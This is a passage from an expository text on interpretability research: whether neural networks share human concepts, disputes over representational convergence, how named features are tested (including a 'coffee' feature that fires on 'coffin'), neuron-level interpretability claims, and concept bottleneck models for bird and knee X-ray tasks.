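CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence. With random labels, a follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that a little visible information about the new class does leak into the altered pictures. With consistently wrong labels, any visible feature the network learned would lower its test score, since a network that had learned that floppy ears mean "cat" would get the real dogs wrong.

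Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while models rely on non-robust features. Suppose a model labels an image "dog" because of a faint pattern that matches nothing people can see. An explanation that cites the dog's ears would be false, and one that describes the pattern would mean nothing to the reader. Methods that force explanations to look natural only hide the problem. In their view, making a model interpretable requires building human assumptions into its training.

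This conclusion depends on how much a given network relies on such features, which the experiments don't measure. They show that a classifier can be fairly accurate using non-robust features alone, and that it will learn them even when the visible evidence contradicts them. But a classifier trained on normal photographs can use both visible and non-robust features, so an explanation that names the visible ones could still be partly right.

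Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, replied that these patterns are useful only for supervised learning, the method Ilyas and colleagues had used, in which every picture comes with a label. Li and colleagues added three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They trained networks by each method on the robust and the non-robust pictures, then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' activations. They scored each result as a fraction of the accuracy the same method reached with normal pictures.

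On CIFAR-10, all four methods kept at least 0.79 of their normal accuracy with robust features, but the worst kept 0.31 with non-robust features. Adversarial examples made for one training method also rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. They also found that the supposedly robust features gave little protection under other training methods or stronger attacks, so the other half of the original account is in doubt too.

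The reply weakens the case that any capable learner would find non-robust features. It does much less to support explaining networks through human concepts. If a supervised classifier depends on a shortcut, a faithful explanation would still have to mention it, even if the shortcut is useless to other networks.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that some of these features may be real patterns in the world that people lack. The results on transfer count against this for most of the features in these experiments, since a real pattern should be useful to more than one kind of learner. The results don't rule it out for some of the features, or for fields such as biology, where people have much weaker intuitions about what matters than about dogs.

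Ilyas and colleagues also found that networks share non-robust features with one another. They trained five architectures on the consistently mislabelled pictures. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. Networks with different designs, all trained with labels, had apparently learned similar patterns that no person can see.

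### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that networks are converging. It proposes that as networks improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and networks trained on them are supposed to learn to represent the things that cast them.

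"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to develop more similar representations as they become more capable. A representation that works for more tasks has to satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations qualify. Larger networks can express more solutions, so if there is a best one, they are more likely to find it. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, which should keep large networks from using their extra capacity to develop complicated representations of their own.

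There is also a mathematical argument for one kind of learner. A contrastive network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under idealized conditions, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where c is a constant. Two things are similar, in other words, if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption, and that no two events produce the same ones. The rates of co-occurrence are then the same for pictures, captions and events, so an image network and a text network will learn the same similarities.

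This assumption fails because real captions leave out most of what an image shows. Huh and colleagues point out that language may not be able to convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect agreement between language and image networks to rise only as far as text and images carry the same information. In support, they found that language models' representations were closer to those of image networks when the captions were more detailed.

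Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from nearest-neighbour overlap, which measures how far two networks agree on which items are most alike. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had representations more similar to one another than those that did badly. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the matching captions to language models, and measured the overlap between the two. Better language models agreed more with image networks. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

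With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the numbers used in later replications, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, an item has between one and two of its ten neighbours in common across the two networks. That is clearly above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

### The 2026 dispute over what converges

In 2026, several groups asked whether the rising scores reflected rising agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways larger networks can score higher without agreeing more. First, wider layers can raise scores on CKA, which compares two whole tables of similarities. CKA gives unrelated representations a positive score that grows with the number of activations per layer relative to the number of items. By contrast, nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level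 of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items, regardless of width. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck.

Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing between pictures and captions, as in the four-item example earlier but with many items and 200 shuffles. They recompute the score each time and take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

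$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

where s_obs is the original score and s_max the highest possible one. When the original score is the best over all pairs of layers, they also take the best over all pairs in each shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language networks. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place items or in the overall arrangement. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

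Two other groups disagreed about the scale at which networks agree. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that comparing nearest-neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once, because nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They used a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the items with the shortest total length. The overlap between networks' trees also grew with capability, but it grew less when the lengths of the links had to match as well.

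*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) used much larger collections of pictures and captions. With more candidates, an item's best match was closer in both the image network and the language model, but it was no longer the same in both. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the shared structure is coarse.

Shi, Han and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), argue that the groups reached different conclusions largely because their tests differed in strictness. Adding pictures while keeping ten neighbours makes the test stricter, since the ten nearest items are then much closer. In their own experiment, the median overlap between image and language networks fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. Chance agreement fell even faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so agreement relative to chance grew. Spanning trees always contain the link from each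 item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links the networks shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeated the local one.

Their most important objection is that the calibration can subtract one layer's chance level from another layer's score. When researchers shuffle the pairing and take the best score over all layers, that score tends to come from the layers whose activations vary in the most independent directions, because these have the highest chance level. The best real score may come from other layers. If the subtracted chance level rises faster with network size than the real score does, calibration will erase or reverse the trend even though the networks are the same.

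Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The numbers below are rank correlations between CKA and model size, averaged over the image networks.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the real score rose faster than the chance level. When the layer was instead fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. However, two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically reliable trend. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

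They also found that the trends can reverse when the preprocessing changes. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before comparing networks. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap. With simple rescaling instead, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Even the local agreement that survived calibration can therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to concepts. For now, the evidence supports little more than some shared neighbourhoods between image and language networks, well above chance.

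### From agreement among networks to agreement with people

Even if the strongest version of the hypothesis is true and all capable networks converge on the same representation, people might still have a different one. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that the hypothesis predicts that better networks will resemble brains only if brains share the same ideal representation. Huh and colleagues briefly suggest that brains and networks may be alike because both have to extract the structure of images, text and sounds. They also mention another possible explanation for convergence. Researchers often try to imitate human performance, so networks may be converging on human-like representations because people keep choosing the designs that produce them.

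Colour is one example in which networks and people agree. Colours were arranged by how often they occur together in pictures, and separately by language models' representations of colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar the colours look to people. But colour is an unusually simple case, with only a few dimensions.

The evidence on objects is less encouraging. In the 2022 odd-one-out tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, better classifiers did not agree with people's choices more often, which suggests that capability alone does not lead networks to human concepts. Training on more varied data did improve agreement, as Wentworth's argument would predict.

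Agreement between two networks doesn't show which concept they share. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose that some internal state occurs whenever a dog is present, and also when a horse is present in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent things that are either dogs or badly lit horses. Correlations can't settle which, and Landau and Keren argue that we need to know what the rest of the system does with the state. Two networks might both put lizards near ferns and get a perfect nearest-neighbour score, and a researcher who labelled the shared feature "animal" would be wrong about both. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

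### Language models and human categories

Language models are an interesting test of whether networks pick up human concepts unprompted. They learn mostly from text that people write using their own concepts, so they should be the networks most likely to pick those concepts up.

An early comparison found that capable networks partly share human concepts. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 word concepts, using dimensions such as emotion, ease of visualization, and links to the senses and to movement. The models matched people closely on dimensions with little connection to the body, but less well on the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. This fits the view that a network comes to share the human concepts that can be learned from its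 training data.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined language models' internal representations as the models inferred concepts from context. These representations predicted people's judgments and corresponded closely to patterns of brain activity. The paper concludes that important aspects of human concepts can be learned from text alone.

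Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) reached a more mixed conclusion in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using a different kind of human data. They digitized three classic psychology studies from the 1970s in which people rated how well items fit categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The ratings show which items people put in a category and which they consider typical of it. Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, though they know both are birds.

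The researchers took the representations of these words from more than 40 language models, with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the words into as many groups as people use. They then compared the groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical. Every model beat chance, and models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. Size mattered little. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. In OLMo-7B, which they followed through training, most of the agreement appeared in roughly the first tenth.

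The models matched people's categories better than their judgments of typicality. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured how close its representation was to that of its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this closeness with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models. BERT reached 0.38, and most of the newer models that generate text were below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings even less closely.

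To explain the difference, they suggest that language models compress more aggressively than people do. They score a way of sorting items X into categories C by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is, which is low when there are a few large categories. The second is the average squared distance between an item's representation e_i and the centre of its category, which is low when categories are tight. Shani and colleagues set β, which balances the two terms, to 1. A lower total means more efficient categories, and the models' categories scored lower than the human ones at every number of categories tested. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that people keep less efficient categories because such categories are more useful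 for flexible reasoning.

The efficiency result is the weakest part of the study. The models' groups had a built-in advantage because k-means makes groups tight, which the second term rewards, while nobody designed the human categories to do well on that term. The scores also had no clear relationship with the models' performance on a standard knowledge test.

The typicality result is harder to dismiss, but it depends on measuring typicality by the distance between words' representations. A model may encode that robins are more typical birds than penguins without placing "robin" closer to "bird". The study that found a close match with human judgments had models infer concepts from context, which may explain some of the difference. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internal representations, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

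On this evidence, language models resemble people more in which things they put in a category than in how they use the category. "The model treated this as a bird" may be a true explanation of an answer about penguins. But a reader could easily mispredict the model's next answer by expecting it to treat penguins as odd birds, as a person would, and to be more cautious in applying what it knows about robins to them.

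## Checking that a feature is the concept it is named for

Capable networks share some of people's concepts and lack others, so a researcher who wants to explain a particular network has to check its features individually. The post hoc method has four steps: find a candidate feature, name it, test where it fires (where its value is well above zero), and test how it affects the output.

### Finding a candidate and naming it

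Some methods start from the name. To build a *linear probe* for favourable film reviews, a researcher collects reviews, marks each one as favourable or not, runs them through a language model and records the activations x at one layer. She then fits a small classifier to the recordings:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher fits w and b so that p is near 1 for favourable reviews and near 0 for the rest. The weights w define a direction in the activations, which is the candidate feature. If the probe also sorts new reviews correctly, the activations contain information about whether a review is favourable. The model may still not use that information, since the researcher built the probe herself.

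*Concept activation vectors*, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, add a check on influence. Freiesleben describes the steps for an image classifier. The researcher gathers pictures that show a concept and pictures that don't, and fits a linear classifier to their activations, as for a probe. The concept's vector v points at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. She then works out whether moving a picture's activations slightly along v would change the network's answer. If h_k(x) is the network's score for class k, the effect of a tiny move is

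$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(x)\cdot v$$

A positive value means that more of the concept would raise the score. The share of a class's pictures with positive values shows how consistently more of the concept would raise that class's score. With this method, Kim and colleagues found that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognize fire engines and another associated aprons with women.

The vector can represent the wrong concept if the pictures are poorly chosen. Freiesleben gives the example of a collection in which basketballs are the only orange objects, so the vector for "basketball" may really be a vector for "orange". The method also can't find concepts that only the network has, because nobody could collect examples of them.

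A direction can even separate new examples well without being the right direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They took the average activations for texts that express a concept and subtracted the average for texts that express its opposite. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 pairs, such as honesty and deception. Vectors built from only eight stories per side sorted new stories well, with median scores of 0.81 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But two vectors for the same pair, built from different sets of eight stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose above 0.9. Contrasting honesty with something other than deception can also give a different direction.

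Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of a few dictionary entries, pose the reverse problem. They supply features without names, and far too many for people to read through. Researchers therefore have a language model do the naming:

1. Collect passages in which the feature fires.
2. Have the language model read them and write a short description of what they have in common.
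3. Give the model only this description and have it predict how strongly the feature will fire in other passages.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real values. The correlation is the description's score.

As Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, this procedure uses only the text that makes a feature fire, so a description can score highly even if the feature has no effect on what the network writes.

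### Where it fires and what it does

The remaining tests are Freiesleben's two conditions. The part must be active when the concept applies, and changing the part must affect the prediction. Ronge and colleagues adopt the same conditions for features in language models.

Taken literally, the first condition is too easy to meet, because a feature that is always active is active whenever the concept applies. Ronge and colleagues found a feature named "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that was active on more than 96% of the words and word fragments in ordinary text. A useful test therefore has to include cases where the concept doesn't apply.

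The check also needs a demanding threshold. Network dissection, an older method for image classifiers, compares the region of a picture where a unit is active with the region where a person has outlined the concept. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. Freiesleben objects that the method counted a score of 0.04 as enough for a match, and that even its showcase examples reached only about 0.30. Units produce blurry maps, so a perfect score is hard to reach, but 0.04 is still very little overlap.

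To see how a feature can pass the first test and fail the second, consider a classifier that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The numbers are invented. A researcher finds a feature that fires on 460 of 500 favourable reviews and on only 30 of 500 unfavourable ones, so it sorts 93% of them correctly. She names it "sentiment". Another feature responds to high ratings in the text, such as "9/10". The classifier multiplies each feature's value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "favourable" if the total is above zero. For one typical favourable review, the sum is:

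| Part of the sum | Value in this review | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sentiment" feature | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "High rating" feature | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Constant | | | −3.0 |
| Total | | | 3.2 |

If the researcher sets the sentiment feature to zero, the total falls to 3.0 and the label stays the same. Even raising the feature to 10 in an unfavourable review with no high rating would add only 1, which leaves the total at −2 and the label unchanged. The feature tracks sentiment accurately but has almost no effect on the label. "The classifier detected positive sentiment" would be a convincing explanation of the label, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens to a glowing review without a rating. The classifier gives that review a total of 0.2 − 3.0 = −2.8 and labels it unfavourable.

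In a real network, a failed removal test is harder to interpret because other features may carry the same information, as with the 37 "airplane" units. The researcher should therefore also remove all the sentiment-tracking features at once. She should compare the result with that of removing the same number of features at random, since any large enough disturbance can change some labels.

A successful intervention can also mislead. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a single direction that pushed a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two other directions each produced their own task, but their sum produced an unrelated third one. These results show that a change in the expected direction at one strength is weak evidence that a feature is named correctly. They don't show that ordinary features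 behave this way, because Hewitt used training to find directions with these properties. Ronge and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a "tennis" feature. At a low setting, it changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer. The model named tennis only when they doubled the setting.

Scherbakov and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They searched samples of 128,000 chats and 128,000 web texts for the passages that matched each direction most strongly, and had another language model check whether these passages expressed the concept. Every one of the 1,036 directions had at least one confirmed example, and nearly all had 16 or more. Adding the directions to a model's activations also pushed its answers toward the named concepts. At the best settings, the answers averaged about 1.2 out of 2 on a score that combined expression of the concept, relevance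 and fluency. This is good evidence that the directions are related to the concepts they are named for. But finding 16 good examples among the top matches doesn't show what else activates a direction, so a coffee direction that also responded to coffins could pass.

### Stand-ins that work only in some contexts

Another difficulty is that the "high rating" feature in the film example could pass both of Freiesleben's tests for the concept "the reviewer liked the film", even though it only detects ratings. If nearly all of the favourable reviews in the test contain a high rating, the feature fires on nearly all of them, and setting it to zero changes the total for the typical review from 3.2 to −2.8.

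According to Freiesleben, the philosopher Florian Boge calls such features "functional concept proxies" and holds that networks develop these instead of learning concepts. A proxy supports the same inferences as a concept in certain contexts, but doesn't capture the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. A person who understands that a reviewer liked a film also expects the reviewer to recommend it to friends, and would recognize the same attitude in a letter or a shrug, but the rating feature supports neither.

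One objection is that people can also have a concept only in part, like a child who struggles to add negative numbers. On that view, a stand-in that worked in enough contexts would gradually become hard to distinguish from the concept. Boge's requirement that a feature be related to other concepts is harder to meet, because a feature could classify every review correctly and still have no relation to anything else the network represents.

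On either view, a test supports a feature's name only for the kinds of input it covered. If the photo service's "animal" feature passed both tests on wildlife photographs, its name is still a guess for cartoons. The best test cases therefore separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it, such as enthusiastic reviews with no rating, or reviews that give a film 9/10 as an obvious joke.

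### A coffee feature that fires on coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested features that others had found and named. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model, with a public set of 32 sparse autoencoders, one for each layer. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, which OpenAI's o4-mini had named. The researchers wanted to see whether results that Anthropic reported in 2024 for one of its own models, which outsiders can't inspect, would hold in a different model.

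A layer 18 feature named "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved as its name suggested. It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. In test sentences with four degrees of connection to coffee, its activation rose with each degree. Turning it up made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita, and turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Features for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as their names suggested.

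A feature in layer 29 was named "references to coffee", but it fired on "coffin" as well as "coffee" because it responded to "coff", one of the fragments into which the model splits words. The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they turned the feature far down, it wrote "casket" instead. The intervention changed the word but kept the idea, as we would expect if the feature stood for the letters. The same intervention on a sentence about coffee might well have seemed to confirm the feature's name.

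Other names failed in similar ways. A "Morocco" feature responded to the fragment "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". A feature named "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on a photographer's exposure settings, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fired after "cup of", even when the cup held poison, but not on "coffee" alone.

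Names also failed to distinguish features from one another. Layer 18 had five coffee features, with names such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each feature, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its description especially well, then measured how strongly all five features responded to them. After rescaling, only two of the five lists drew the strongest response from the feature they were chosen for. Across the whole model, more than 150 features had "coffee" in their descriptions. Three of these had identical descriptions but fired on different words and had different effects.

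The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand. They say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, but argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern if people plan to rely on the method for safety. Some of their interventions were also extreme. In their formula, a setting of −1 switches a feature off, but they turned the "coff" feature down to −20, which pushes it far outside the values it takes in normal use.

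When a feature's name is wrong, it is often unclear whether the autoencoder merged several concepts into one feature or the naming model described a good feature badly. A better name would fix the description of the "coff" feature, and an automatic check could probably have caught the error if it had included a few texts that mention coffins. But ordinary text mentions coffee much more often than coffins, so a random sample would rarely include such texts. Even with a correct name, the feature would be of little use to anyone looking for human concepts, since people group coffee with coffins only by spelling.

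### The 2026 claims about single neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to be named for one concept. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had worked on that network, argued that researchers had misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both.

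Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, extends the argument to language models. It treats a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles." In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

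According to the essay, many neurons seem mixed because of how they grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the end result might think the neuron combined unrelated things.

In November, Anthropic published related evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, in which Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute. Each neuron in a language model's main processing layers adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Shone and Dunlap found that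 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts: a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description covers only what makes it fire and doesn't mention John. Describing its output makes the neuron much easier to understand.

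In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by both what made them fire and what they contributed. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's optimistic essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. An older paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that explanations based on the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on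 the main directions in which its activations vary. Cammarata could reply that later designs fixed flaws in early ones, which is how the essay explains the untidy last layers of InceptionV1.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raises a different problem. The group measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each word or word fragment to lose only a little accuracy. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a single clear function, a complete account of how the model processes one word would be far too long to read. The group has not yet tested the 90% figure.

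### One job is not yet one human concept

Even if the 90% estimate is right, it doesn't follow that 90% of neurons carry concepts people share. The "coff" feature has a single, well-defined job, but "coff" isn't a concept people share. A neuron that detects V shapes also has a well-defined job, but "it detected a cat" would be a false account of its response.

The number of functions a neuron has also depends on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. The John neuron fires on two unrelated subjects, but in both it promotes the name "John". "It was about to write the name John" is therefore a fair explanation in both contexts, while "it was thinking of the apostle" would be wrong for the password tool. The "do it yourself" neuron developed in an orderly way, but knowing what the phrase means gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to the letters "iy".

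Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept. They define a neuron's jobs by its roles in the network's calculations and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. This is sensible for understanding the network, but it means their results aren't direct evidence about human concepts.

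AI agents ran experiments on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The second result is more impressive because it connects the description to what the neuron does. The first test is easier because it uses random text as the comparison. A description that said "coffee" when the neuron responded to "coff" would also do well on it, since random passages seldom contain other words with those letters, such as "coffin".

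These results make it more likely that people can describe what many neurons do, but people can describe a neuron without already sharing its concept. A researcher can always invent a word for a grouping that people have no concept for, but readers then have to learn the network's concept before they can understand the explanation.

### When the words come afterwards

With post hoc labelling, the network learns to group things during training, and people then look for a word that fits each group. If the network and people share a representation, they group things the same way, so the word already fits. An explanation such as "It detected coffee" can read the same whether the feature covers what people call coffee or every word that starts with "coff".

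Readers use a feature's name to predict how it will respond to new inputs. If a feature is named "coffee", they draw on what they know about coffee and expect the feature to respond to an espresso but not to a funeral. These expectations will mostly be right, even in untested cases, if the network groups drinks as people do. If someone chose the name by looking at the feature's strongest examples, each expectation is a further hypothesis about the feature.

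Post hoc labelling can reveal groupings that nobody would have thought to look for. For example, discovering the "coff" feature could help an engineer understand why a model avoided the word "coffin". An intervention test is still needed even when a network shares a concept with people, because the network may not use that concept.

Labels require more evidence, though. The autoencoders in the coffee study contain about a million features, and each name has to be tested separately. The tests should cover where the feature fires, including on near misses, and what changes when someone alters it. Confirming that the layer-18 feature tracks coffee gives little reason to trust the name of the layer-29 feature, even though the two names are almost the same.

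## Building a network that decides through named concepts

A designer can choose the concepts first and train the network to compute its answer from them, instead of testing names for a million features afterward. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that interpretability has to start in training, and the best-known advocate of building it in is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it agreed with the model in every case, it could replace the model. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a judge or doctor usually can't tell whether the case at hand is one of them.

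Rudin also rejected the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. When many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. For example, a short list of rules using age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use.

Such rules need inputs that already mean something, such as a person's age. A single pixel means almost nothing, so an image network first has to turn pixels into inputs that a readable rule could use.

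### Two functions and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model does this with two functions. The first, g, turns an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, into a value for each named concept, such as how likely it is that the wing is red. The second, f, computes the answer from those values alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The hats mark predictions, while c and y are the true concepts and answer. Training requires pictures labeled with both the concepts and the answer, but the finished model takes only a picture as input.

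Systems like this recognized faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a simple way to convert an ordinary network. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match its concept. They compared three ways to train the two functions:

- **Independent:** train g to predict the concepts, and separately train f to predict the answer from the true concepts.
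- **Sequential:** train g first, then train f on g's predictions.
- **Joint:** train both at once, adding the errors in the answer to the errors in the concepts.

With L_Y for the error in the answer and L_C for the error in one concept, joint training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where i runs over the training pictures and j over the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose units have names but no reason to deserve them.

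Independent training trains f on the true concept values, so f can learn to use only the information in those values. The other two methods train f on g's outputs, so f can learn to use small differences between those outputs. Joint training can also change g to make those differences more useful to f.

### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on two tasks. One was grading osteoarthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use for grading, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

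| Model | Typical error in knee grade (scale 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it reduced accuracy on the bird task by a few percentage points. The bottleneck models predicted about 97% of the bird attributes correctly. Linear probes fitted to the ordinary network, as in post hoc interpretability, predicted about 91% correctly.

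The main attraction was that a person could correct a concept and see the answer change. If the model predicts a bone spur and a radiologist sees that the spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that value and have f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the recorded labels. For knee images, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For bird images, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes.

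The bird result is probably optimistic. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the attributes that most of its members had. Each correction therefore gave the model information about what was typical of the species it had to identify. The simulated experts also never made mistakes.

Corrections helped most after independent training, as we would expect, since f had learned from true values. But in one jointly trained model for grading knees, with λ = 0.01, replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. The predicted values must have been useful to f for some reason other than being correct.

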